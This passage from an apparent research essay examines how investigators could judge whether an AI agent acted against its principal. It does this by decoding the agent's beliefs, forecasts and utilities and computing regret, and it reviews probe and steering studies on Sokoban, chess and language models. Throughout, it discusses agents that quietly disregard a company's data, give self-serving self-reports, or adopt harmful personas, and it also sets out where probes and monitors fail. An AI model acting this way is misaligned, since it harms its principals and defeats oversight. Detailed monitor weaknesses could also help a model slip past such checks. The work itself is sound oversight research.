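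Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Llama example questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 by how strongly its activations had encoded one of the answers, then had it label new questions the same way. On the pronoun task, adding an activation for the implausible answer barely changed Llama's labels. The researchers attribute this null result to a weak signal. But in the earlier experiment, similar additions had moved Llama's preference between answers in the intended direction 82.6% of the time. Someone who had looked only at the labels would have concluded that the activation had no effect.

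The most dangerous mistake is to treat a belief as unused when the agent holds it but does not care about its implications. If an agent gives no weight to lost data, for example, steering its credence in disk failure will not change its choice. An investigator who discards the belief for that reason loses her evidence against the kind of agent she is trying to catch.

She can guard against this by steering the same representation in a decision where the belief matters to the agent whether or not it cares about the company's data. For example, she could ask the agent to schedule an upgrade that a failing disk would interrupt. Even an agent that only wanted to finish quickly would then have a reason to replace the disk first. If steering changes its choice there, the agent has the belief and can act on it, so its indifference in the original case needs another explanation.

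## Reading what the model expects each action to cause

The regret calculation needs the agent's forecast of what each action would do, even if a probe reads its belief about the disk perfectly. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the disk is failing but upgrades anyway because it thinks the upgrade tool saves a copy of the data first. It doesn't, and the company loses its data. If the investigator uses the true consequences, upgrading has an expected utility of −85 and backing up has 4.1, so the regret is 89.1. By the agent's own forecast, upgrading has a utility of 10 whether or not the disk is failing, and the regret is zero. Using the true consequences therefore makes the agent look reckless or malicious when it was wrong about the tool.

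Using the true consequences can also let a bad agent pass. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.02 in disk failure wrongly believes that the upgrade wipes the disk, and upgrades anyway. Upgrading was the best action given the true consequences, so the agent passes. But the agent expected upgrading to be worth −90 and backing up to be worth 5.96. It chose an action it expected to be much worse for its principal, and passed only because it was wrong about what the upgrade does.

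An agent may also be unsure what an action will do. Let *f*(*o* | *a*, *s*) be the probability it gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The expected utility of *a* is then

the sum, over all states *s* and outcomes *o*, of *b*(*s*) × *f*(*o* | *a*, *s*) × *U*(*o*).

If the agent is 95% sure that the disk is failing, and thinks an upgrade on a failing disk would destroy the data with probability *r*, upgrading is worth 10 − 95*r*. That beats backing up only if *r* is below about 0.06, so a vague hope that the tool saves a copy would not be enough to justify the upgrade.

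The calculation requires a separate forecast for each action, including the ones the agent rejected. It does not require knowing what would have happened under another action given the same hidden disturbance, which *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) calls an individual counterfactual.

A probe might read the agent's next action, the outcome it expects from that action, or the outcomes it expects from the alternatives. The next action is the easiest to decode, because the agent's behaviour supplies the labels, and Arghal and colleagues decoded it with some success in their grids. But an investigator who knows that the agent is about to upgrade still doesn't know what it thinks the upgrade will do.

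### Routes in Sokoban

Some of the most detailed evidence on expected outcomes comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The networks learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game to plan with.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions trace the route the network plans for each box. The researchers then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network push a box along the longer of two routes. Adding them at the last layer worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

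The agent's moves determine a box's route, so these probes read expected consequences of the chosen plan. In some levels they also detect a plan that the network later drops, such as a direct route to a target that turns out to be blocked. However, the researchers trained the probes on what the agent eventually did. A decoded route therefore shows the network's current plan, and when the route disappears, we can only guess that the network predicted the obstacle.

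*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported no evidence that the network holds two plans at once or compares their value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found something close to both in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They identified parts of the activations that each represent pushing a box in a particular direction. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes remained.

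This makes it harder to choose when to take the reading, because the agent's forecasts for the actions it rejected may be gone by the last moment at which it could have acted differently.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a Q function, which gives the value of taking each action in each state, but the resemblance is loose. In training, the network loses 0.1 points for every step, yet the activations do not fall as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and a built-in bias helps to break ties. A true Q function would provide nearly everything needed to calculate regret by the network's own estimates, but subtracting one of these activations from another as though they were expected scores would give the wrong regret.

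The network's weights are more promising. Some of them encode how a push changes a box's position, and others stop planned routes from running through walls. In principle, researchers could use these weights to work out what the network expects from any push, even one it never considers. This would probably be harder for an agent that manages servers.

### Rejected moves in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a network that proposes a move from the current position without searching through continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that this network represents future moves in the best line of play and that these representations affect its output.

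The same seems to be true of moves it might reject. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly split between two moves. Cruz took activations from an altered board and used them to replace those at the square where one move's follow-up would land. This often made the network more likely to choose the other move. So what would happen after a move seems to affect whether the network rejects it, although Cruz cannot say whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

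Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, come closest to decoding the consequences of an action not taken. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output favoured another. Probes could still identify the player's next move in the rejected line up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But they selected positions where the network had already found the right move and could follow it up, so the result provides little evidence about moves the network never favoured.

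The network has a second output, which estimates the result of the game. In 97.0% of these puzzles, its estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the network's own choice. If the network's aim is to win, its choice has positive regret by its own evaluation. This comparison depends on the true rules of chess, because someone has to make each move and give the network the resulting board. The network may not have made this evaluation when it chose.

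These failures also show that regret can arise without a rival aim. The last layers increasingly favour safe moves, and steering against this tendency recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. Caution probably helps in most chess positions, but it works badly in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

### Whether the current attempt will succeed

Researchers have found internal estimates in language models of whether the current attempt is going well. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for one in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the criterion. The researchers took the next paragraph the player writes and averaged the activations after the point where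 it meets the criterion, such as after the dash. They then subtracted the average from before that point to get a direction, the value axis.

On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished text before the successful word or symbol from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95. Outside the game, after Qwen had attempted problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, activations along the axis predicted whether it would say its answer was correct, with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say a partial solution would succeed and less likely to change course, and steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

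In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a model's activations whether its final answer would be right. They trained each prediction to match the one at the next token, and the last to match the actual result. They then removed the least important inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons (here, single numbers in the list of activations) were enough to make the prediction.

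These neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 before the model started writing its answer. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.52, so the activations contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. But question length alone gave 0.62, so much of the prediction may reflect how hard the question looks. The probe also has the label problem, since Xu and colleagues trained it on whether the answer was right. The value axis is somewhat better in this respect, because the researchers compared it with the model's own judgements of its work.

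Xu and colleagues also set the most important 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. They warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, in which case zeroing them might have damaged the model more generally. In one layer accuracy fell to 1.2%, a surprisingly large drop if the model lost only its estimate of how well it was doing. However, the model's recall of facts hardly changed in the one layer where they tested it.

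### Why one score is not a forecast for each option

Suppose one of these methods shows that the agent is 90% confident in its upgrade. This does not tell us whether it should have backed up, since it might have been 99% confident in that. In reinforcement learning, the value *V* of a situation is the average of the values *Q* of the available actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each:

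*V* = *P*(upgrade) × *Q*(upgrade) + *P*(back up) × *Q*(back up).

If *Q* is a probability of success and the agent upgrades 99% of the time, raising *Q*(back up) from 0 to 1 raises *V* by only 0.01, so even a perfect reading of *V* would reveal almost nothing about *Q*(back up).

Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen to prefer a particular word when choosing from a list, which raised how often the models picked it from 27% to 88%. When the researchers wrote each option into the model's answer in turn, the axis ranked the preferred word highest in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Training made almost no difference to the axis readings at the same words in the user's list. Steering the activations at a listed word along the axis did not make the model choose that word more often. The researchers conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than the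 appeal of the options.

An investigator could copy this method by writing "I'll upgrade now" into one copy of the session and "I'll back up first" into another, then reading the axis in both. Xu and colleagues did something similar. They had models write four candidate next steps in a mathematics problem and continued with the one their probe scored highest, which raised average accuracy to 72.3%, from 66.1% when choosing at random. But in both cases researchers take the reading after the model has started on the option, so the model may never have made that estimate when it was choosing. The gap between 36.2% and 88% also suggests that such readings can differ greatly from what drives the choice.

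Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an idealised agent for which the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is proportional to the difference in their values. Inferring the value of every rejected action from these probabilities would always give the most probable action the highest value, so the agent's usual choice could never have any regret.

The most serious problem is that a success score depends on both what the agent expects and what it is trying to do. An agent that cares only about finishing the upgrade could be very confident of success while expecting to destroy the data. To apply the company's utility, the investigator needs to know whether the agent expected the data to survive.

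### Substitutes for decoding the forecasts

The studies of matrix games and mazes avoided the problem by using the true rules in place of the model's expectations. This is reasonable if the rules are simple, the prompt states them, and the model applies them correctly when tested. It is much less safe when an agent uses unfamiliar software, because the agent's mistakes are often about what a command will do.

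Another option is to ask the agent. The investigator copies the session as it stood just before the choice, then asks one copy what the server would be like an hour after an upgrade and another what it would be like an hour after a backup. Repeating each question many times in fresh copies gives a rough probability for each outcome. A question like "Would the upgrade destroy the data?" might alert the agent to a danger it had not thought of. Even with neutral wording, the answer, like any self-report, may not match the forecast the agent used.

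Researchers could also train a probe to read forecasts. In a test environment, they can save the state of a server, run each action from that state, and record whether the data survive. This provides labels for the rejected action as well as the chosen one. As with beliefs about the disk, they would need sessions in which the agent's forecast is wrong, perhaps because the tool's manual falsely states that the tool makes an automatic copy.

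Editing the manual also tests the agent's behaviour. If the agent serves the company and upgraded because it trusted the promised copy, deleting that promise should make it back up the data first. If it still upgrades without a backup, it may not care about the data, or it may expect the upgrade to be harmless for some other reason.

### Options the agent never considered

If the agent never thought of backing up, there may be no forecast to decode. The investigator can still ask for one, but then she has to decide whether backing up was really available to the agent, and her answer can determine the verdict. For an agent with a credence of 0.10 in disk failure that considered only upgrading, the regret is as follows, using the earlier diagnostic that lowers utility by 1:

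| Actions counted as available | Best action | Regret of upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Upgrade | 0 |
| Upgrade, back up | Back up | 5.8 |
| Upgrade, back up, run the diagnostic | Run the diagnostic | 8.4 |

The test is too lenient if it compares the chosen action only with others the agent considered, since an agent that considers one action always passes. But including everything the agent could physically have done makes the test too strict, because some ingenious sequence of commands would nearly always have been better.

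An agent's inclinations can also affect which options it considers, so a failure to consider an option is not necessarily mere ignorance. When Leela searches, it spends more time on moves that its network already favours. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine could recover the winning moves its network had rejected, but that it had to search longer because of the last layer's preferences. An agent that cares little about the company's data might similarly be slow to think of protecting them.

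A sensible compromise is to ask the agent, in fresh copies of the session, how it might proceed, and to count an action as available if the agent readily suggests it. If it suggests a backup in 95 of 100 copies, the investigator should include the backup. If it never suggests the diagnostic but correctly predicts the result when someone else suggests it, the case is less clear, and she should calculate the regret with and without the diagnostic.

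## Reading utilities from activations and choices

To calculate regret from the agent's beliefs and forecasts, the investigator also needs a number for how good each outcome is. She can get the company's actual utility from the company, but she has to study the agent to learn its estimate of that utility or its own utility, and that evidence is much less direct.

### Asking the company

Only differences in value matter, so the company doesn't have to say what its data are worth overall. The investigator can ask the company for the largest chance of losing the data it would accept to avoid the delay of a backup. Suppose we set the value of a quick upgrade at 10 and the value of an upgrade after a backup at 6, as in the server example, and the company answers 4%. It is then indifferent between an upgrade after a backup and a gamble with a 4% chance of losing the data and a 96% chance of a quick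 upgrade. If losing the data is worth *L*, then 0.04*L* + 0.96 × 10 = 6, so *L* = −90.

This works because the question includes the probability. Gilboa (2013) points out in *Savage's Theorem* that we can measure someone's probabilities if we know her utilities. Here we do the reverse and use a known probability to measure a utility.

People answer such questions unreliably, though. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The investigator should therefore ask in several ways and check whether the verdict is the same across the range of answers.

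She could also look at the company's past behaviour, such as whether it paid for backups. But a company that skipped them may have cared little about its data, or may have been careless. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which plays the role of a utility, and a planner, which is whatever process turns that reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

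Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help much in inferring her values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she values nothing and acts as she does anyway. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, in which she wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably picks the worst way to get it. Their argument that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is partly informal, but it seems right that we cannot infer how rational someone is from behaviour alone. We have to assume something about her rationality before we can infer her values.

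### The agent's estimate of the company's utility

The investigator can ask fresh copies of the agent's session the same question: what chance of losing the data would the company accept? If the agent says 30%, it assigns lost data a utility of about −3 on the company's behalf. If its credence that the disk is failing is 0.10, upgrading is then the best action by that estimate. But the answer is a self-report, and an agent that didn't care about the data would have an obvious motive to give the same one.

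In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a larger scale. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate how American politicians would rank policies, and treated the results as approximations of the politicians' own preferences. This method is useful for the belief-relative test because it shows the model's beliefs about what someone else wants, even when those beliefs are wrong.

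A probe for this estimate would face the label problem again, because it might learn the company's wishes, the agent's view of those wishes or the agent's own preferences. The investigator would need sessions in which all three differ. For example, she might include a company that values speed above its data and another whose instructions are misleading about its priorities.

### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

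There is much more evidence about models' own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug. They repeated each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

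P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preference in 92.0% of the pairs that the researchers had left out of the fitting. For a simulated model that chose at random, the figure was 50.3%.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 6,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and carried out the one it chose. The researchers then gave it single tasks and trained a linear probe to predict each task's fitted utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

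On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the fitted utilities for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the text did worse, which suggests that the original probe was not just recognising the kind of task. Recognising it would help the probe predict utilities, since a model that prefers mathematics will tend to prefer most mathematics problems.

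Better evidence comes from changing the preferences and keeping the tasks the same. When the prompt included "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated with the model's choices at about 0.95. The researchers also set preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loved mathematics and hated cheese, then giving it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority, but changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

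Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. At the greatest strength they report, Gemma chose a task with probability about 0.99 when they added the vector at that task's tokens and about 0.01 when they subtracted it. A random vector had no effect. Steering had a far smaller effect on beliefs in the games.

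There are reasons for caution, however. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing some of the results. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the project, found that steering changed the choice probability by only about 17%, even though the pairs tested were ones on which Gemma was undecided. The researchers later searched for the layer where steering worked best. Steering hardly worked on Qwen, where the probe was more accurate. In a pilot with ten pairs, it shifted the choice probability by at most 0.06 at a strength similar to that used on Gemma, and by at most 0.17 at much greater strengths.

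Gemma also doesn't need this direction to choose. When the researchers removed it from the activations, at least 98% of the choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more of them. The model probably represents its preferences in several places, so the probe may estimate them well without reading the representation that determined a particular choice.

### Whose preferences the probe reads

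Language models can play different characters, or personas, and their preferences change with the character. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a man who took pleasure in cruelty. They then gave it 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote the start of a compliant reply to each. Without the persona, the probe scored the harmful requests 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones, but with the persona it scored them 1.15 higher. For the probe on the text-encoding model, the difference only shrank, from −3.23 to −1.01.

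We would expect this reversal from a probe that reads the model's current preferences. But it appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after the reply. In Qwen, and in Gemma when they read the activations at the end of the request, the difference shrank but did not reverse.

So "the model's own utility" may have no single value, even for one set of weights. The investigator should read it in the session where the agent acted, but a probe trained on ordinary sessions may work badly there. For the evil persona, the ordinary probe's scores correlated at only 0.243 with the utilities fitted to the persona's choices. Assuming Gemma's usual preferences was worse, since they correlated at −0.146 with the persona's. In the earlier report, the probe's correlation was −0.16 for a version of the same character.

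The results were worse when the researchers trained the persona into the model's weights. After they trained Qwen to behave sadistically, the ordinary probe's scores had a correlation of −0.10 with the model's utilities. A new probe trained on the sadistic model reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable. The ordinary probe's failure is worrying because an AI system with a rival aim is likely to have acquired it in training. The evidence is mixed, though. For every fine-tuned character the researchers tested in a smaller Llama model, the ordinary probe did better than assuming that preferences hadn't changed.

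### Value and truth on the same axis

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on preferences between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. They tested it on statements that both models could correctly identify as true or false. The average scores of the true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-14B. They had the model support or oppose 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and found the direction along which its activations varied most. They then had it judge claims about alphabetical order, such as that *a* comes before *b*, and found a direction that separated true claims from false ones. These claims' positions along the two directions correlated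 at 0.995.

Steering along the value direction also changed the model's factual answers and the reasons it gave for them. For example, it put "ice" before "house" and gave the reason that *i* comes before *h*. An investigator who tried to change only what an agent wants might therefore also change what it believes.

These directions may not mix value with belief. Lu and colleagues' tasks all asked the model to approve or reject something, so their direction may partly represent a readiness to say yes. Gilg and colleagues either asked the model to say a statement or presented the statement as its answer, and a model trained to be honest may prefer saying true things. When they told Gemma it was a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false statements reversed to −1.84. This suggests that the direction follows what the current persona would like to say rather than what the model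 believes.

But the investigator cannot assume this for the server. Suppose she reads a low score for "the data are destroyed" from an agent that is sure the data are safe. The score may be low because the agent would dislike losing the data, or because it thinks the sentence is false, so an agent that did not care about the data could look as if it cared a great deal. She can partly fix this by comparing outcomes the agent considers equally likely, so that differences in belief cannot explain the differences in score.

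### From liking a task to valuing an outcome

The regret calculation requires the value of losing the company's data compared with the value of finishing late. Even a perfect reading of how much a model likes each task would not provide that comparison. An agent might prefer writing upgrade scripts to copying files and still care a lot about the data. A preference between tasks can also reflect how hard the tasks look, what results the model expects and which requests it has learned to refuse.

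Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes, which is closer to what the test needs, but ranking outcomes that are sure to happen is not enough to identify the best action under uncertainty. The four outcomes in the server example are worth 10, 6, 4 and −90. If we replace −90 with −10, their order stays the same, but upgrading becomes the best action at a credence of 0.10.

The Thurstonian model estimates the distances between outcomes as well as their order, by assuming that an agent chooses less consistently between outcomes of similar value. But if an agent avoids losing the data every time, its choices show only that the difference in value between keeping and losing the data is large compared with the noise. The difference may still be too small to justify a backup when the disk has a 10% chance of failing. The scale is also arbitrary, because multiplying every μ and σ by the same number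 leaves every choice probability unchanged. A regret of 2 on one agent's fitted scale therefore can't be compared with a regret of 2 on the company's.

The investigator can use gambles here too, by asking the agent what chance of losing the data it would itself accept to avoid the delay. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utility a model assigns to a gamble matches the average utility of its possible outcomes. The match was closer in more capable models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves.

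But answers to hypothetical questions may predict a model's actions poorly. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and measured how often it picked the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6% of the time, though larger models did so more often.

### Why a fitted utility makes choices look optimal

Calculating regret with the agent's own fitted utility is also circular. Suppose the agent upgrades in all 100 sessions in which its credence in disk failure is 0.10. A utility that fits those choices has to make upgrading at least as good as backing up, so upgrading has zero regret however much the company loses.

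Yamin and colleagues' restriction on utilities rules out one that simply rewards whatever the agent did. But a utility that gives little weight to the data satisfies the restriction and makes all 100 upgrades optimal.

Real fits are imperfect, so the regret is rarely exactly zero, but any remaining regret may only reflect a poor fit, as with the values fitted in the grid world. Testing the utilities on new choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, guards against overfitting but not against the circularity. An agent that sacrificed the company's data at every opportunity would be very predictable, so its fitted regret would be close to zero. A probe has the same problem if it is trained on utilities fitted to choices, as Gilg and colleagues' probe was.

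The investigator can do better by fitting the agent's utility to other decisions, such as gambles with stated probabilities, and then applying it to the upgrade. If the upgrade has high regret, the agent acted against preferences it showed elsewhere, although its preferences may have differed between the two settings. Using the company's utility avoids the circularity entirely, provided that it is obtained from the company and not inferred from the agent's actions.

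### The ambiguity between belief and utility

We also can't tell from an agent's choices how much of its behaviour comes from its beliefs and how much from its values. In the server example, the first agent in the table below values upgrading 4 more than backing up if the disk is healthy and 94 less if it is failing. The second agent thinks failure is three times as likely but minds losing the data much less.

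| | Minds more about the data | Thinks failure more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the disk is failing | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of upgrading if the disk is healthy | 4 | 5.14 |
| Advantage of upgrading if the disk is failing | −94 | −31.3 |
| Credence × advantage, healthy | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.7 × 5.14 = 3.6 |
| Credence × advantage, failing | 0.1 × (−94) = −9.4 | 0.3 × (−31.3) = −9.4 |
| Expected advantage of upgrading | −5.8 | −5.8 |

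Both agents choose to back up, and each would lose the same expected utility by upgrading instead. Their choices depend only on the products of credence and utility difference, which are the same for both agents.

Offering the agents more actions doesn't help. Let *p*(*s*) be one agent's credence in state *s* and *u* its utility. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that we can replace *p* with any credences *q* that are above zero in every state, and every action will keep the same expected utility if we multiply *u* in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). For the server, this means multiplying the utilities by 0.9/0.7 if the disk is healthy and by 0.1/0.3 if it is failing.

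This is consistent with Leonard Savage's proof that, if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with only one possible set of credences. Her utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Baccelli explains that the credences are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In the server example, this assumption doesn't constrain the utilities, because each of the four outcomes occurs in only one state.

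The investigator could add an outcome that can occur whether the disk is failing or healthy, such as winning a point. She could then let the agent choose between a bet that wins a point if the disk is failing and one that wins a point if it is healthy. If the agent prefers the second bet, it presumably thinks the disk is more likely to be healthy than failing. But this assumes that a point is worth the same to the agent either way, which she cannot establish from its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the credences and utilities derived from Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, although they may be the best explanation of its preferences.

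We can infer from their choices that both agents in the table would upgrade a disk they knew to be healthy and back up one they knew to be failing. But we can't determine how much weight they give each state because they think it likely, and how much because of what is at stake in it.

Baccelli points out that, in the extreme case of this ambiguity, giving a state zero credence leads to the same choices as being indifferent to everything that could happen in it. An agent that is certain the disk is healthy will always upgrade, and so will one that doesn't care what happens if the disk is failing. An observer can't tell from any set of choices among these actions whether the agent is honestly mistaken or indifferent to the company's data.

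### What a decoded belief adds

A decoded belief can distinguish these cases. If the probe returns 0.10, the agent is not certain that the disk is healthy, so certainty cannot explain why it always upgrades. For the agents in the table, an investigator could tell from a reading of 0.10 or 0.30 which set of utilities matches the choices.

Even a single choice then limits what the agent's values could be. Suppose the agent upgrades when its credence that the disk is failing is 0.10. If it chose the action that maximized its own expected utility, 0.9 times the gain from upgrading a healthy disk must be at least 0.1 times the loss from upgrading a failing one. The agent therefore counts the loss as at most 9 times the gain. For the company, the ratio is 94/4, or 23.5, so the agent gave the data less weight than the company does.

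However, the belief reading has to be independent of the agent's choices and values. Researchers who train the probe on choices have already assumed how to divide belief from utility. The overlap between value and truth could cause the same problem less visibly. An agent that wants to upgrade might produce a low reading for "the disk is failing" because it dislikes the idea, and the investigator would mistake a preference for a belief.

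The limit of 9 also depends on the assumption that the agent chose well given its own beliefs and utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as one way people fall short of rationality, so decoding the belief reveals only part of the planner. An agent could care about the data as much as the company does, believe that the disk has a 10% chance of failing, and still upgrade because it never considered the two together. And if the agent did give the data less weight, we can't tell from its choice whether it cared less than the company or had misjudged how much the company cared.

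## How probe errors become wrong verdicts

Every input to the regret calculation is an estimate. Even when the probe measures the right belief, a modest error can make the verdict badly wrong.

### Errors near the switch point

Suppose the agent's credence that the disk is failing is 0.03, and it upgrades. At that credence, upgrading is worth 7 and backing up is worth 5.94, so the agent should pass. But if the probe returns 0.06, the calculation gives 4 for upgrading and 5.88 for backing up, and the agent fails with a regret of about 1.9. Conversely, if the agent upgrades with a credence of 0.06 and the probe returns 0.03, the agent passes even though backing up was the better choice given its credence.

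Such a small error matters here because the stakes are high if the disk is failing. Above the switch point of 0.041, the regret of upgrading is 98*p* − 4, so every 0.01 added to the reading adds about 1 to the regret. The verdict is therefore most sensitive to probe errors in high-stakes decisions, which investigators most want to judge correctly.

Fortunately, many readings will not be close to a switch point. Suppose the probe's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the weighted sum that a logistic probe computes before converting it into a probability. An agent that upgrades at a credence of 0.03 would fail the test about 26% of the time. It would almost never fail at a credence of 0.001 and almost always fail at 0.30.

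A mistaken probe reading doesn't always change the verdict, just as a mistaken belief doesn't always change an action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which questions models about their situation instead of reading their activations, warns that when a model gets a fact wrong and then acts wrongly, the factual mistake may not have caused the action.

### Taking the best of many noisy estimates

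The action with the highest estimated utility may have come out on top only because the error in its estimate happened to favour it.

Suppose the agent has ten equally good actions, and the investigator's estimate of each one's expected utility has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The agent's choice doesn't depend on these errors, so the estimate for the chosen action is correct on average. But the highest of the ten estimates is on average about 1.5*s* too high. The investigator therefore measures an average regret of about 1.5*s* for the chosen action, although its real regret is zero.

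| Equally good actions | Average regret shown | Choices that show some regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 90% |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 99% |

Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse. An investigator who lists more actions to avoid excusing a negligent agent makes the effect worse. The effect mostly disappears if the chosen action is better than the others by several times *s*. Errors that affect every action equally cancel out. The independent errors come mainly from the forecasts and utilities, which the investigator must estimate separately for each action.

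Errors in the decoded belief can also inflate regret, even if they average out to zero, because regret can't fall below zero. Suppose an agent upgrades at a credence of 0.03 and the probe returns 0.01 or 0.05, equally often. The regret is zero for the first reading and 0.9 for the second, so it averages 0.45.

A vague probe can instead make a suboptimal action look optimal, as may have happened in the maze. If two agents upgrade at credences of 0.01 and 0.07, their regrets are zero and 2.86, respectively. A probe that returned the average credence, 0.04, for both would give each a regret of zero.

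### When bad actions are rare

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, meaning that, by the agent's own beliefs, another action would have been much better for the principal. Suppose also that the test catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or about 4.5%.

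If a person quickly reviews each flagged session, reading about 22 of them to find one bad action may be well worth it. But treating a flag as proof that the agent acted against its principal would be very unfair.

The figures are better when the test is applied only to accidents, because bad actions are probably more common among them. If 1 accident in 10 involved a bad action, the same error rates would make 84% of the flags correct. But a probe that tracks the truth instead of the agent's belief does worst on accidents. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of the blameless accidents, only about 35% of the flags would be correct.

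### Three methods that failed as warnings

These error rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for the regret test. The closest evidence comes from research on whether probes can warn of bad behaviour. One example is *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, which Fomin, David and LeVi wrote for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They asked whether researchers can use a model's activations to detect harmful text or tool use before the model produces it, and tested three methods, each on a different family of models.

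| Method | Apparent success | Check it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: a direction separating a fine-tuned version from the original | It told the two versions apart perfectly (AUROC 1.000) | It never crossed its warning threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued unsafe text |
| Llama-3.1-8B: probes at the end of an unsafe opening written for the model | They identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (0.999) | The best predictor of later behaviour reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the commoner outcome; transfer between domains gave no benefit in five of six cases |
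| Gemma-3-27B: directions for emotions, read and steered in a blackmail scenario | The readings made sense as descriptions of the scenario | Two versions of the scenario had indistinguishable activations until their inputs differed; the steering effects looked less specific beside those of unrelated directions, such as cats and weather |

The Gemma result about identical openings was inevitable, since a transformer's activations at any point depend only on the text so far. For the same reason, no probe reading can predict an action that depends on text the model has not yet received.

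The investigator already knows what the agent did, so the regret test doesn't need to predict the action. It needs a probe that decodes the situation as the agent sees it. The paper's main criticism of these probes is therefore less damaging to the regret test than to a warning system.

The other failures are more relevant. The Qwen direction worked perfectly on the contrast used to build it but was useless for its intended purpose. The steering check is stricter than a comparison with a random vector. If steering an agent towards "the disk is failing" makes it back up its data, researchers should check that steering it towards "weather" does not.

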